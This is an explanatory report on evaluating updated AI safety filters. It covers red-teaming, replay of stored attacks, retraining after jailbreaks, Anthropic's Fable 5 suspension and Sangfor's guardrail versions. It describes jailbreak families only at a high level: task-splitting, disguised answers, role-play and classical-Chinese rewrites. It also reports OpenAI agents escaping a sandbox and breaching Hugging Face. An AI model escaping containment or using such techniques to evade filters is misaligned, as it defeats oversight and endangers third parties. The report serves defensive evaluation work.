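# When updated AI safety filters can rely on earlier evaluation results

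## What an evaluation of a safety filter shows, and what an update can change

A safety filter is any component that flags or blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model. Developers also call it a classifier, guardrail or monitor. They put filters around a model (the underlying model) because teaching the model itself to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals.

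Companies test safety filters at length and then keep changing them, sometimes within days. After each change, the developer can inherit the earlier result, which means treating it as evidence about the new version without repeating the evaluation. Or it can run a re-evaluation, a fresh test of either the whole changed version or only the parts that the change affects. The reasonable choice depends on what the earlier evaluation established, and filters differ in the input they take and in how people test them.

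### What a filter reads

The most familiar filters read text, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes two designs. A prompted classifier is a language model given the text and a plain question, such as whether the text contains harmful content. A trained classifier is a language model tuned on labelled examples to return a probability of harm. Either can read the user's input or the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers seem harmless on their own.

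A probe is a small classifier whose input is the underlying model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt) rather than text. Since the model computes these anyway, running the probe takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Reusing old evaluation results is harder with probes because developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

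When a model works as an agent, running code and using tools by itself, its actions may be harmful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor for such actions. Activation classifiers run at every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which search the agent's tool use and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

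Developers usually stack several filters. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that used more. Changing the first stage changes which traffic reaches the second, even if the second stage stays the same. This is one reason to test filters together as well as separately.

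### Rates from a fixed test set

The simplest evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts that testers have labelled as harmful or benign. The filter scores each prompt and flags those at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Researchers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold may lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate, but it can't do the reverse, so a measured pair of rates applies only to the threshold used.

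Developers care a lot about false positives because nearly all traffic is benign. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter has a miss rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers therefore tend to choose a tolerable flag rate first and accept the resulting miss rate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

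A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input *H* scores higher than a random benign input *B*:

AUROC = P(score(*H*) > score(*B*)), with ties counting half.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The measure is useful for comparing classifiers, but it can hide how many harmful prompts a filter misses at a low false-positive rate. For example, a filter that scores 99% of harmful prompts above every benign one and the remaining 1% below every benign one has an AUROC of 0.99. So does a filter that scores every harmful prompt above 99% of the benign ones and below the other 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the first filter misses 1% of harmful prompts and the second misses all of them. Outsiders also often cannot compute AUROC. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails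 without score-based measures, partly because several commercial products return only a verdict and no score.

Sampling error is a smaller concern with such rates than differences between test prompts and future ones. Ten misses in 1,000 prompts give a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, but only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. Kramár and colleagues kept separate error rates for short prompts, long prompts, conversations of several turns and known jailbreaks, and found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. Tests of the models themselves have a similar limitation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

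Fixed tests also exist for filters on actions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The recording is a good test to keep because every later version of the monitor can be tested on it. However, it covers only one incident, and the recorded agents cannot react to the new monitor.

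### Hours of search from red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that search for inputs that defeat the filter. The goal is usually to find a universal jailbreak, one attack strategy that defeats the safeguards across most questions in a harmful domain. The result describes what a given amount of effort achieved. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, report that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on their final system, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

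A miss rate has to be measured on a set of prompts that testers fixed before they saw how the filter would respond. This result can't be read as a miss rate, because red-teamers choose each attempt based on the last one. Their attempts are not a random sample, and an hour of one person's search is not equivalent to an hour of another's. A miss rate is also an average, and attackers don't have to spread their attempts evenly across prompts. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it again and again, so a filter with a 1% miss rate offers effectively no protection against that person.

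Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. An older system had 13 in 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (0.009 per thousand). These figures help to compare systems that faced similar searches, but they measure how much a given group of searchers found. The counts are also small. If the two systems had been equally weak and the findings independent, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four.

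A footnote in the same paper gives a better reason for caution. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against a later, two-stage system. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. They had searched by different means, and the defence had not become any weaker in between. The number of attempts also matters a good deal. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), summarising the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts.

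A filter can also improve on fixed tests without becoming more resistant to red-teaming. The techniques of Kramár and colleagues improved accuracy on fixed test sets but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. So a developer that reruns only the fixed tests after an update has checked only part of what the original evaluation covered.

### What can change

Some updates change only the filter's code. Engineers rewrite it to run faster or move it to other hardware, and they intend all of the filter's decisions to stay the same.

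The threshold is almost as easy to change. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block out of caution. It made this band wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models.

Retraining is harder to reason about, because it can shift any decision. Kramár and colleagues found that probes varied a lot with the random starting point of their training, so even a repeat run on the same data may give a noticeably different filter. New data can help in one place and hurt in another. Kang and colleagues tested successive versions of Meta's LlamaGuard on the same benchmark:

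| Share of unsafe examples caught | LlamaGuard 2 | LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | LlamaGuard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 36.3% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| European data protection rules | 60.2% | 24.5% | 3.4% |

Each version looks like an improvement in the first row, but the other rows contain regressions, which are things that an earlier version did correctly and a later one gets wrong. A regression on a single test input is called a negative flip. The results a developer announces with a fix can be similarly narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to the attack that prompted the fix, and claims about other attacks need separate evidence.

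The policy that a filter enforces can change too. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and says that it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them. Either change can make labels in the test set out of date. For example, after an item is removed, a prompt that used to count as a miss may now be a correct pass.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these changes has happened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's filters shortly after launch and got a normal answer within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A higher threshold,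 new training or a narrower policy could each produce a drop like that, and each would leave a different part of the old evidence valid.

The system around a filter can also change while the filter stays the same. If the underlying model is replaced, a probe will read different activations. The new model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating, for example, is easier to detect when a model writes out its intention to cheat.

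An update can also change the product around the filter. Allowing longer inputs matters, given what happened to the probes trained on short ones. The way the product treats a flagged request matters too. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers to certain requests about building advanced AI models without telling users. After an outcry, it chose to hand such requests openly to a less capable model. The same classifier could be used in both arrangements, but under the open one an attacker can see which prompts it catches.

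Finally, publishing an attack can by itself make an existing weakness more severe. In a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the top score for discoverability to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Severity can also fall over time. For example, a jailbreak that helps find a software flaw matters little once every ordinary scanner detects that flaw.

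In practice, developers make these changes together. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI met with the UK's AI Security Institute roughly weekly and worked through more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some reports led to product fixes, some to fixes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers.

### One filter, five events

A hypothetical filter helps distinguish the cases. It reads users' prompts, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and flags those that score 0.5 or above. Version 1.0 flags 990 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, a miss rate of 1%, and it also flags 1% of benign prompts. In 400 hours of red-teaming, nobody has found a universal jailbreak. Then one of the following happens.

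1. Engineers rewrite the code for speed and mean to leave every decision unchanged. Does anyone need to run the 1,000 prompts again, and would that be enough?
2. Users complain about false alarms, so the developer raises the threshold. The classifier is the same. Which of the old results survive?
3. A researcher reports a new attack, and the developer retrains the filter until it blocks nearly every example. Can the new version keep the 990 old catches on its record? What about the 400 hours?
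4. The company swaps in a new underlying model and leaves the filter's files alone. Does evidence from the old pairing hold for the new one?
5. Someone publishes an attack that no red-teamer had tried. The developer has changed nothing. Is the evaluation still good?

If a developer relies on an earlier result that no longer holds, the updated filter has a weakness that nobody has tested for, and people are less likely to look for it because the result is reassuring. But requiring a full evaluation before every patch leaves known weaknesses open in the meantime.

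The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a case of the second problem (CNAS, 2026). Outside researchers reportedly jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its launch, and Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The seriousness of the weakness is still disputed; Anthropic called it potentially narrow and not universal.

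Repeating the 400 hours of red-teaming after the retraining in event 3 would delay the invented filter's update by two weeks, assuming five red-teamers each work 40 hours a week. During that time, version 1.0 would stay in service, and the reported attack would still work against it.

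## Anthropic's classifiers: from red-teamed prototypes to the replacement filter for Fable 5

Anthropic has faced this trade-off repeatedly with its constitutional classifiers, the filters it puts around Claude models to stop them from helping with weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what the filter should allow and block, and language models use the rules to generate example conversations for training. To change the policy, staff edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter. This makes updates fairly quick, but each one produces a filter that nobody has attacked yet.

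Anthropic has documented two such updates in some detail. In May 2025 it deployed new classifiers, relying partly on tests of older ones. In the summer of 2026 it replaced the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5 within three weeks, after outsiders found a way around it.

### The prototype and the public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

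The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did and was not practical to deploy. The researchers then trained a more practical filter, built on a smaller model and with new rules about chemical weapons, which raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attacks held out from training when the filter was on, against 14% without it. This filter had less evidence behind it than the prototype, which people had spent thousands of hours trying to break.

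Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge in which people got past a filter from the same family. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of expected details and reported the score to the participant. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after answering seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last.

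Most of the jailbroken answers were also worse than an unprotected model's. On the sixth question, for example, they averaged 6.0 points, against 9.6 for a model without safeguards, though on the second question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic attributes the lower scores partly to participants moving on as soon as they had a passing score. The grader's feedback probably helped participants too. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of it, and a real attacker without a chemist to ask would have had nothing similar.

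The prototype and the filter in the public challenge were tested with different participants, questions and rules, so the difference in results may not mean that the prototype was stronger. It is safer to treat "no universal jailbreak found" as a result for the prototype against the people who attacked it, not as a property of constitutional classifiers in general.

### Why the production filter could not simply inherit the result

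The safeguards report dates from May 2025, when Anthropic had to argue that its filters met AI Safety Level 3. The company's own policy sets this tier for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Anthropic cited the public challenge as part of its argument, although the filters going into production were different from those the challenge had tested.

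Anthropic says that it made the production classifiers smaller and aimed for fewer false positives, so it gives "no guarantee" that they are equally robust. It adds that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, which matters because the challenge was about chemical weapons, while the automated tests on the new version were about biology. Attackers were also likely to improve, since filters of this kind were not yet standard when the challenge ran.

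A smaller classifier that flags fewer harmless requests could easily be weaker, so Anthropic needed evidence about the new version itself. If Anthropic had kept the same classifiers and only lowered the threshold, 33 hours would have been a reasonable minimum to quote. Any attack that beat the production version would then also have beaten the version in the challenge, so finding one should have been at least as hard as before.

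Some of this came from new red-teaming, in which participants in the bounty programme and other testers found several ways to extract information from the pre-release classifiers. The answers were mostly poor, and Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all the weaknesses. It does not say how many hours the red-teaming took, so the results are hard to compare with those from the 33 hours of the public challenge. The numerical comparison between versions came from automated tests.

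### Replaying stored attacks

Anthropic compared the versions most directly by replaying old attacks. It had kept prompts and answers from bounty testing of an early version. It selected the attacks that drew out at least half of the details in an unprotected model's answer, and ran both the earlier system and the release candidate on them. The earlier system, which seems to be the prototype that the 405 invited people attacked, had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. It blocked 93.1% of the selected attacks, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%.

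The argument from these numbers goes roughly like this:

1. The earlier system did well against human red-teamers.
2. The release candidate does better than the earlier system on stored attacks.
3. So the release candidate would probably do at least as well against human red-teamers.

Step 3 follows only if a filter's score on stored attacks is a good guide to how it holds up when people search for its weaknesses. One reason to doubt this is that the attackers developed their prompts against an early version, by seeing what it blocked, making changes and trying again, and nobody had yet done this to the release candidate.

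In a simplified example, filters A and B each miss 1% of the strategies an attacker might try, and their misses are unrelated. Red-teamers search for weaknesses in A until they have 100 strategies that beat it. When the developer replays these strategies against both filters, A blocks none and B blocks about 99. B looks much better, but the two filters are equally good, and the result would have been reversed if the red-teamers had started with B.

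Anthropic's test was much less lopsided, since the earlier system still blocked 93.1% of the stored attacks. But if the earlier system's weaknesses shaped those attacks, the comparison favours the newer system, and the published figures do not show how much of the 5.2-percentage-point gain comes from this bias.

The overall percentages can also hide regressions. On 1,000 stored attacks, these rates would mean 69 misses for the earlier system and 17 for the release candidate. Anywhere from none to all of those 17 could be attacks that the earlier system caught, so the developer has to compare the two versions attack by attack to find any regressions.

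Replay is much more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If a stored attack gets through, the new filter has a real weakness, however the attack came about.

Anthropic's other automated test was broader. A biology expert wrote 25 harmful questions, and the company applied many known jailbreak techniques to them to produce about 10,000 prompts. It left out techniques so complicated that even an unprotected model could not answer the resulting prompts. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of the prompts, all but about 30.

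If the 10,000 prompts were independent, the true miss rate would be between 0.2% and 0.4%. But they are not independent, because they are about 400 variations on each of 25 questions. The 30 misses may be scattered at random, or they may all come from one technique. The miss rate is 0.3% in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who knows the technique has a reliable way past the filter. A breakdown by technique would be more informative here than more prompts.

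Stored attacks should also be replayed through the whole product, even after updates that leave the classifier unchanged. During the invited programme, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it. A replay that checks only the classifier's scores would miss a bug like this.

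Overall, I would not read the replay as evidence that a new attacker would need 33 hours.

 It supports a narrower claim, that the move to smaller classifiers had not cost Anthropic its protection against the attacks it already knew.

### Retraining in under an hour

The same report describes an experiment on patching a filter quickly after the developer learns of a new attack. The method comes from Peng and colleagues' *Rapid Response* (2024). A language model writes many variations on a few reported jailbreaks, a step called "jailbreak proliferation", and the developer retrains the filter on these variations. On their own benchmark, Peng and colleagues found that this made attacks much less successful, including some of a different kind from those in the training data, while refusals of benign requests rose modestly.

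Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues and split them by date. It generated variations on the earlier half, retrained the classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days.

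Splitting by date is sensible because it resembles real use, where a filter is trained on earlier attacks and then faces later ones. But the later attacks were not independent of the earlier ones, since the same person could have written prompts in both halves and reused a favourite trick. Cunningham and colleagues later ran a stricter test of their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, all from red-teamers whose attempts had never gone into the training data.

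The larger limitation, as with the replay, is that the people who wrote the later attacks were targeting the original classifier and could not adapt to the retrained one. The 0.53% figure therefore describes attackers who don't change their methods. It is useful because many people copy jailbreaks they find online, but it is a poor estimate for someone who notices that a jailbreak has stopped working and looks for another.

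The retraining also raised the false-positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer who had tested only the attacks would have seen a twentyfold improvement and missed this increase. Anthropic thinks the classifier had become more likely to block biology in general, and that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this.

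An evaluation of one to two hours can cover stored attacks and benign questions quite well, but it can't include anything like the public challenge, where the fastest of the four successful participants needed 33 hours. Waiting for such a test before every patch would make fixes too slow. In its safety argument, Anthropic assumes that highly effective universal jailbreaks will be publicly available for no more than about one day in every five to ten, which depends on fixing them quickly. It seems reasonable to release a patch after the short evaluation, as long as nobody quotes the old filter's red-teaming hours as a result for the patched one.

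### New red-teaming for each new design

Anthropic repeated the red-teaming for larger changes, partly because two families of attack had got past the existing classifiers in further testing. One spreads a harmful request across harmless text, and the other disguises the answer.

These attacks also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two figures than reassured by the drop, because the gap suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

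They then built and tested three new systems in turn. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

| System | Model behind the filter | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
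| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system combines a probe with a separate classifier and uses less than a twentieth of the computation of the previous generation. Because the design was so different, the researchers could not have assumed that the exchange classifier's results would apply to it. Red-teamers spent the 1,700 hours mentioned earlier, about ten months of full-time work for one person, testing this system.

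Even so, the results don't clearly show that the final system is stronger than the two-stage one. If both were equally weak, a difference at least as favourable to the final system would appear by chance about half the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments for the two-stage test, and the underlying model changed twice over the series. They argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifier accounts for most of the protection. The new red-teaming does provide direct evidence, which no replay could have provided, that the cheaper system held up well under a serious search.

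The researchers still used stored attacks to compare designs, including different ways of weighting the probe against the classifier. For each pair of classifiers, they chose the weighting that did best on the stored attacks and then reported its success rate on the same attacks. Scores chosen this way tend to be slightly too good. That is acceptable when picking a design, but the chosen design then needs a test that wasn't used to choose it.

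False positives were easier to remeasure. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in "shadow" mode, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting what users see. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. A shadow run needs no red-teamers and tests the new version on current traffic, so a developer who can do one has little reason to rely on an old false-positive rate.

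### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the cybersecurity filter at launch, which had the same general design as the final system above. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that Fable 5's filter blocked.

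Anthropic had tested this filter at length, and SC Media reports the main results. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, though participants found two that worked on particular tasks. An automated attacker that could backtrack and try another route when blocked succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The filter also flagged 407 of 410 attempts to run ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, but it took an average of 27 turns to do so.

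Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on the suspension described earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government's order came on June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

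Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It also says the technique worked only on low-risk requests within the filter's safety margin. If that is right, the bypass is consistent with the launch results, which included two narrow jailbreaks and did not rule out more.

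The company trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong".

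### What the evidence covers

The published results concern two different filters and quite different sets of attacks:

| Evidence | Filter | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 hours of bounty testing | June | Whatever participants tried |
| 5.4% success for an automated attacker | June | Whatever the attacking model tried, mostly on simple tasks |
| 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts flagged | June | Direct attempts at the tasks |
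| Over 99% blocked | July | The technique in Amazon's report |
| CAISI's assessment | Both | Not published |

The evidence is good for the reported technique, because Anthropic tested the new filter on the attack it was meant to stop. However, the company does not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the prompts. A persistent attacker could also get past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make this less of a concern.

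For every other attack, the only published evidence about the July filter is CAISI's assessment, which Anthropic reported without giving hours, methods or rates. CAISI gave the same favourable verdict on the June filter, which had let Amazon's technique through. A filter can therefore receive this verdict and still have narrow gaps, and the verdict does not show whether the July filter has more or fewer of them than the June filter.

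There is only some support for applying the June results to the July filter. The new classifier flags more benign coding requests, which suggests that it became stricter in at least that area, and Anthropic was trying to close one gap, not redesign the filter. But a filter can become stricter about coding and still miss content in other areas that it used to catch. The versions of LlamaGuard compared earlier improved on social media content while getting much worse on data protection.

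Much of this would be easy to check. Anthropic could run the automated attacker, the ExploitBench tasks and any stored bounty attempts against the July filter without recruiting anyone. It may well have done so, but its announcement includes no such results. Repeating the bounty hours would take the most work, since ten people working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks.

Fable 5 was offline, so that delay would not have given attackers time to exploit the old filter's known weakness, as it normally would. Waiting still harmed legitimate users, who had no access to the model. Part of the suspension was also spent training the new classifier, so a full repeat would probably have kept the model offline for longer.

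After the relaunch, Anthropic published the list of cybersecurity categories described earlier. The post contains no new test results, but it lets outsiders judge what a result means by comparing a blocked or answered request with the intended policy. Under one of the rules, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. As those models improve, the correct label for a prompt in a reused test set can change from "block" to "allow", even if the filter and the wording of the rule stay the same.

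### What carried over to later versions

In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Tests of the retrained filter showed about 85% fewer biology blocks. For harmful requests, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger", and gives no miss rate.

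The launch filter's miss rate is very weak evidence of how much the retrained filter misses. A filter that blocks nearly all biology will catch nearly all harmful biology without having to distinguish it from harmless biology. The retrained filter does have to make that distinction, so its misses depend on an ability that the launch version hardly needed. The evidence that users get fewer false alarms is much more precise than the evidence that the filter still catches what it should.

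Fable 5.1, released on September 1, has a new underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company is deploying it with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic changed the cybersecurity policy and tested again. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. A block that counted as correct for Fable 5 can therefore be a false positive for Fable 5.1. The new filter also blocks fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did.

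Anthropic's rerun of its automated attacker is a good example for other developers. Since its earlier reports, Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven, switched to a newer model for detecting cheating and settled on eight runs per model. Old and new scores would not have been comparable, so the company ran the revised test on Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and two other existing models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Retesting older models takes more computation than quoting their old scores, but it keeps changes in the test from being mistaken for changes in the filter.

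Anthropic also brought in outside red-teamers again, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, using the same tasks as in the tests of Fable 5 and Opus 5. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of these they had divided a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. A filter can pass every test on single requests and still let through a task divided this way, so divided tasks are worth including in the tests for each new version.

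In some of the comparisons, it is unclear which filter Anthropic means. By September, Anthropic had used two cybersecurity filters and two biology filters for Fable 5. "The same biological safeguards" as Fable 5 could refer to the very broad filter from June or the narrower one from August, and the evidence for the two is quite different. Giving each filter a version number, separate from the model's name, would make clear which one is meant.

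The June system card documents one change more clearly. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic changed how Fable 5 treats requests about building advanced AI models. The company listed the change at the front of the document, rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote that no longer applied. It kept its findings about the first version of the safeguard and labeled them as such.

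## Sangfor's frequently retrained guardrail and regression testing between versions

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese cybersecurity company, retrains its guardrail whenever a new kind of threat gets past it, which can happen several times a month. By comparison, Anthropic retrained filters for Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Sangfor's guardrail through six rounds of retraining. The paper gives scores for every version on every test set, so readers can check how each update changed the guardrail's performance on threats the update was not meant to address.

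### Six rounds of retraining

The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run alongside a much larger model. It reads a request or a single exchange and labels it harmful or benign. Version 0 went into production on March 30, 2026. Each later version in the paper responds to a threat that the version in service had missed. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, framing it as role-play, and disguising it as mathematical notation. The other three were subjects missing from the guardrail's training data, namely false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

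At the start of a round, staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half of them harmful, in about five hours. The system spends another three hours checking these and dropping many that the current version already classifies correctly and confidently. Training takes six hours on eight GPUs, which brings the whole round to about 16 hours. Two of the six rounds needed a further stage of training and took 24 hours.

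When staff did the same work by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and they handled at most three or four a month. Between April and June, the automated system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

Sangfor trains each version of its guardrail from the same base model, on all the data it has kept so far, instead of building on the previous version. Old threats therefore stay in the training data, which makes the guardrail less likely to stop detecting them. But each version is a new classifier, so any of its decisions may differ from the previous version's.

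### What the release rule checks

The system decides whether to release a version by its F1 score, which combines misses and false positives:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false positives)

"Catches" are harmful prompts that the filter flags, and the paper multiplies the score by 100. A version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped no more than 5 points from the previous version on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. A version in between gets the extra stage of training, which penalises misses more heavily than false positives.

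A bar of 95 is less strict than it sounds, because a filter that never flags a benign prompt can reach it while missing 95 of 1,000 harmful ones.

The F1 score also does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On role-play, Ming and colleagues report that version 0 caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of the benign ones in the test set. Version 5 caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the benign ones. The F1 score rose from 84 to 98, nearly all because of fewer false alarms, but someone who saw only the F1 scores might think the guardrail had become much better at catching role-play attacks.

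The 5-point allowance for earlier threats is generous too. The test set for dangerous safety advice has only 128 harmful prompts. If all errors are misses, the guardrail could go from 2 misses to 14 in one round and still qualify for release. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before, misses could rise again to 24 in the next round. Comparing every version with the best earlier score would prevent that second increase.

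*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a different kind of update. Sandoval and Topcu leave the safety classifier unchanged and train small probes on its internal states to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. When traffic changes, they retrain the probes and test them on fresh data. They accept the new probes only if recall has not fallen by more than a preset amount and the share of harmless content wrongly blocked has not risen by more than its own limit. Because the limits are separate, a fall in false alarms cannot make up for a rise in misses. The repaired system met this standard in 79 of 100 simulated changes within a fixed labelling budget. The remaining cases went to fine-tuning of the classifier itself, which they treat as a last resort.

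### What happened to the earlier threats

Sangfor's guardrail did much better than its release rule required. The table gives F1 scores for the six threats and for two of the six general benchmarks the researchers tracked.

| Test set | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (round 1) | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims (round 2) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
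| Dangerous safety advice (round 3) | 61.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling (round 4) | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
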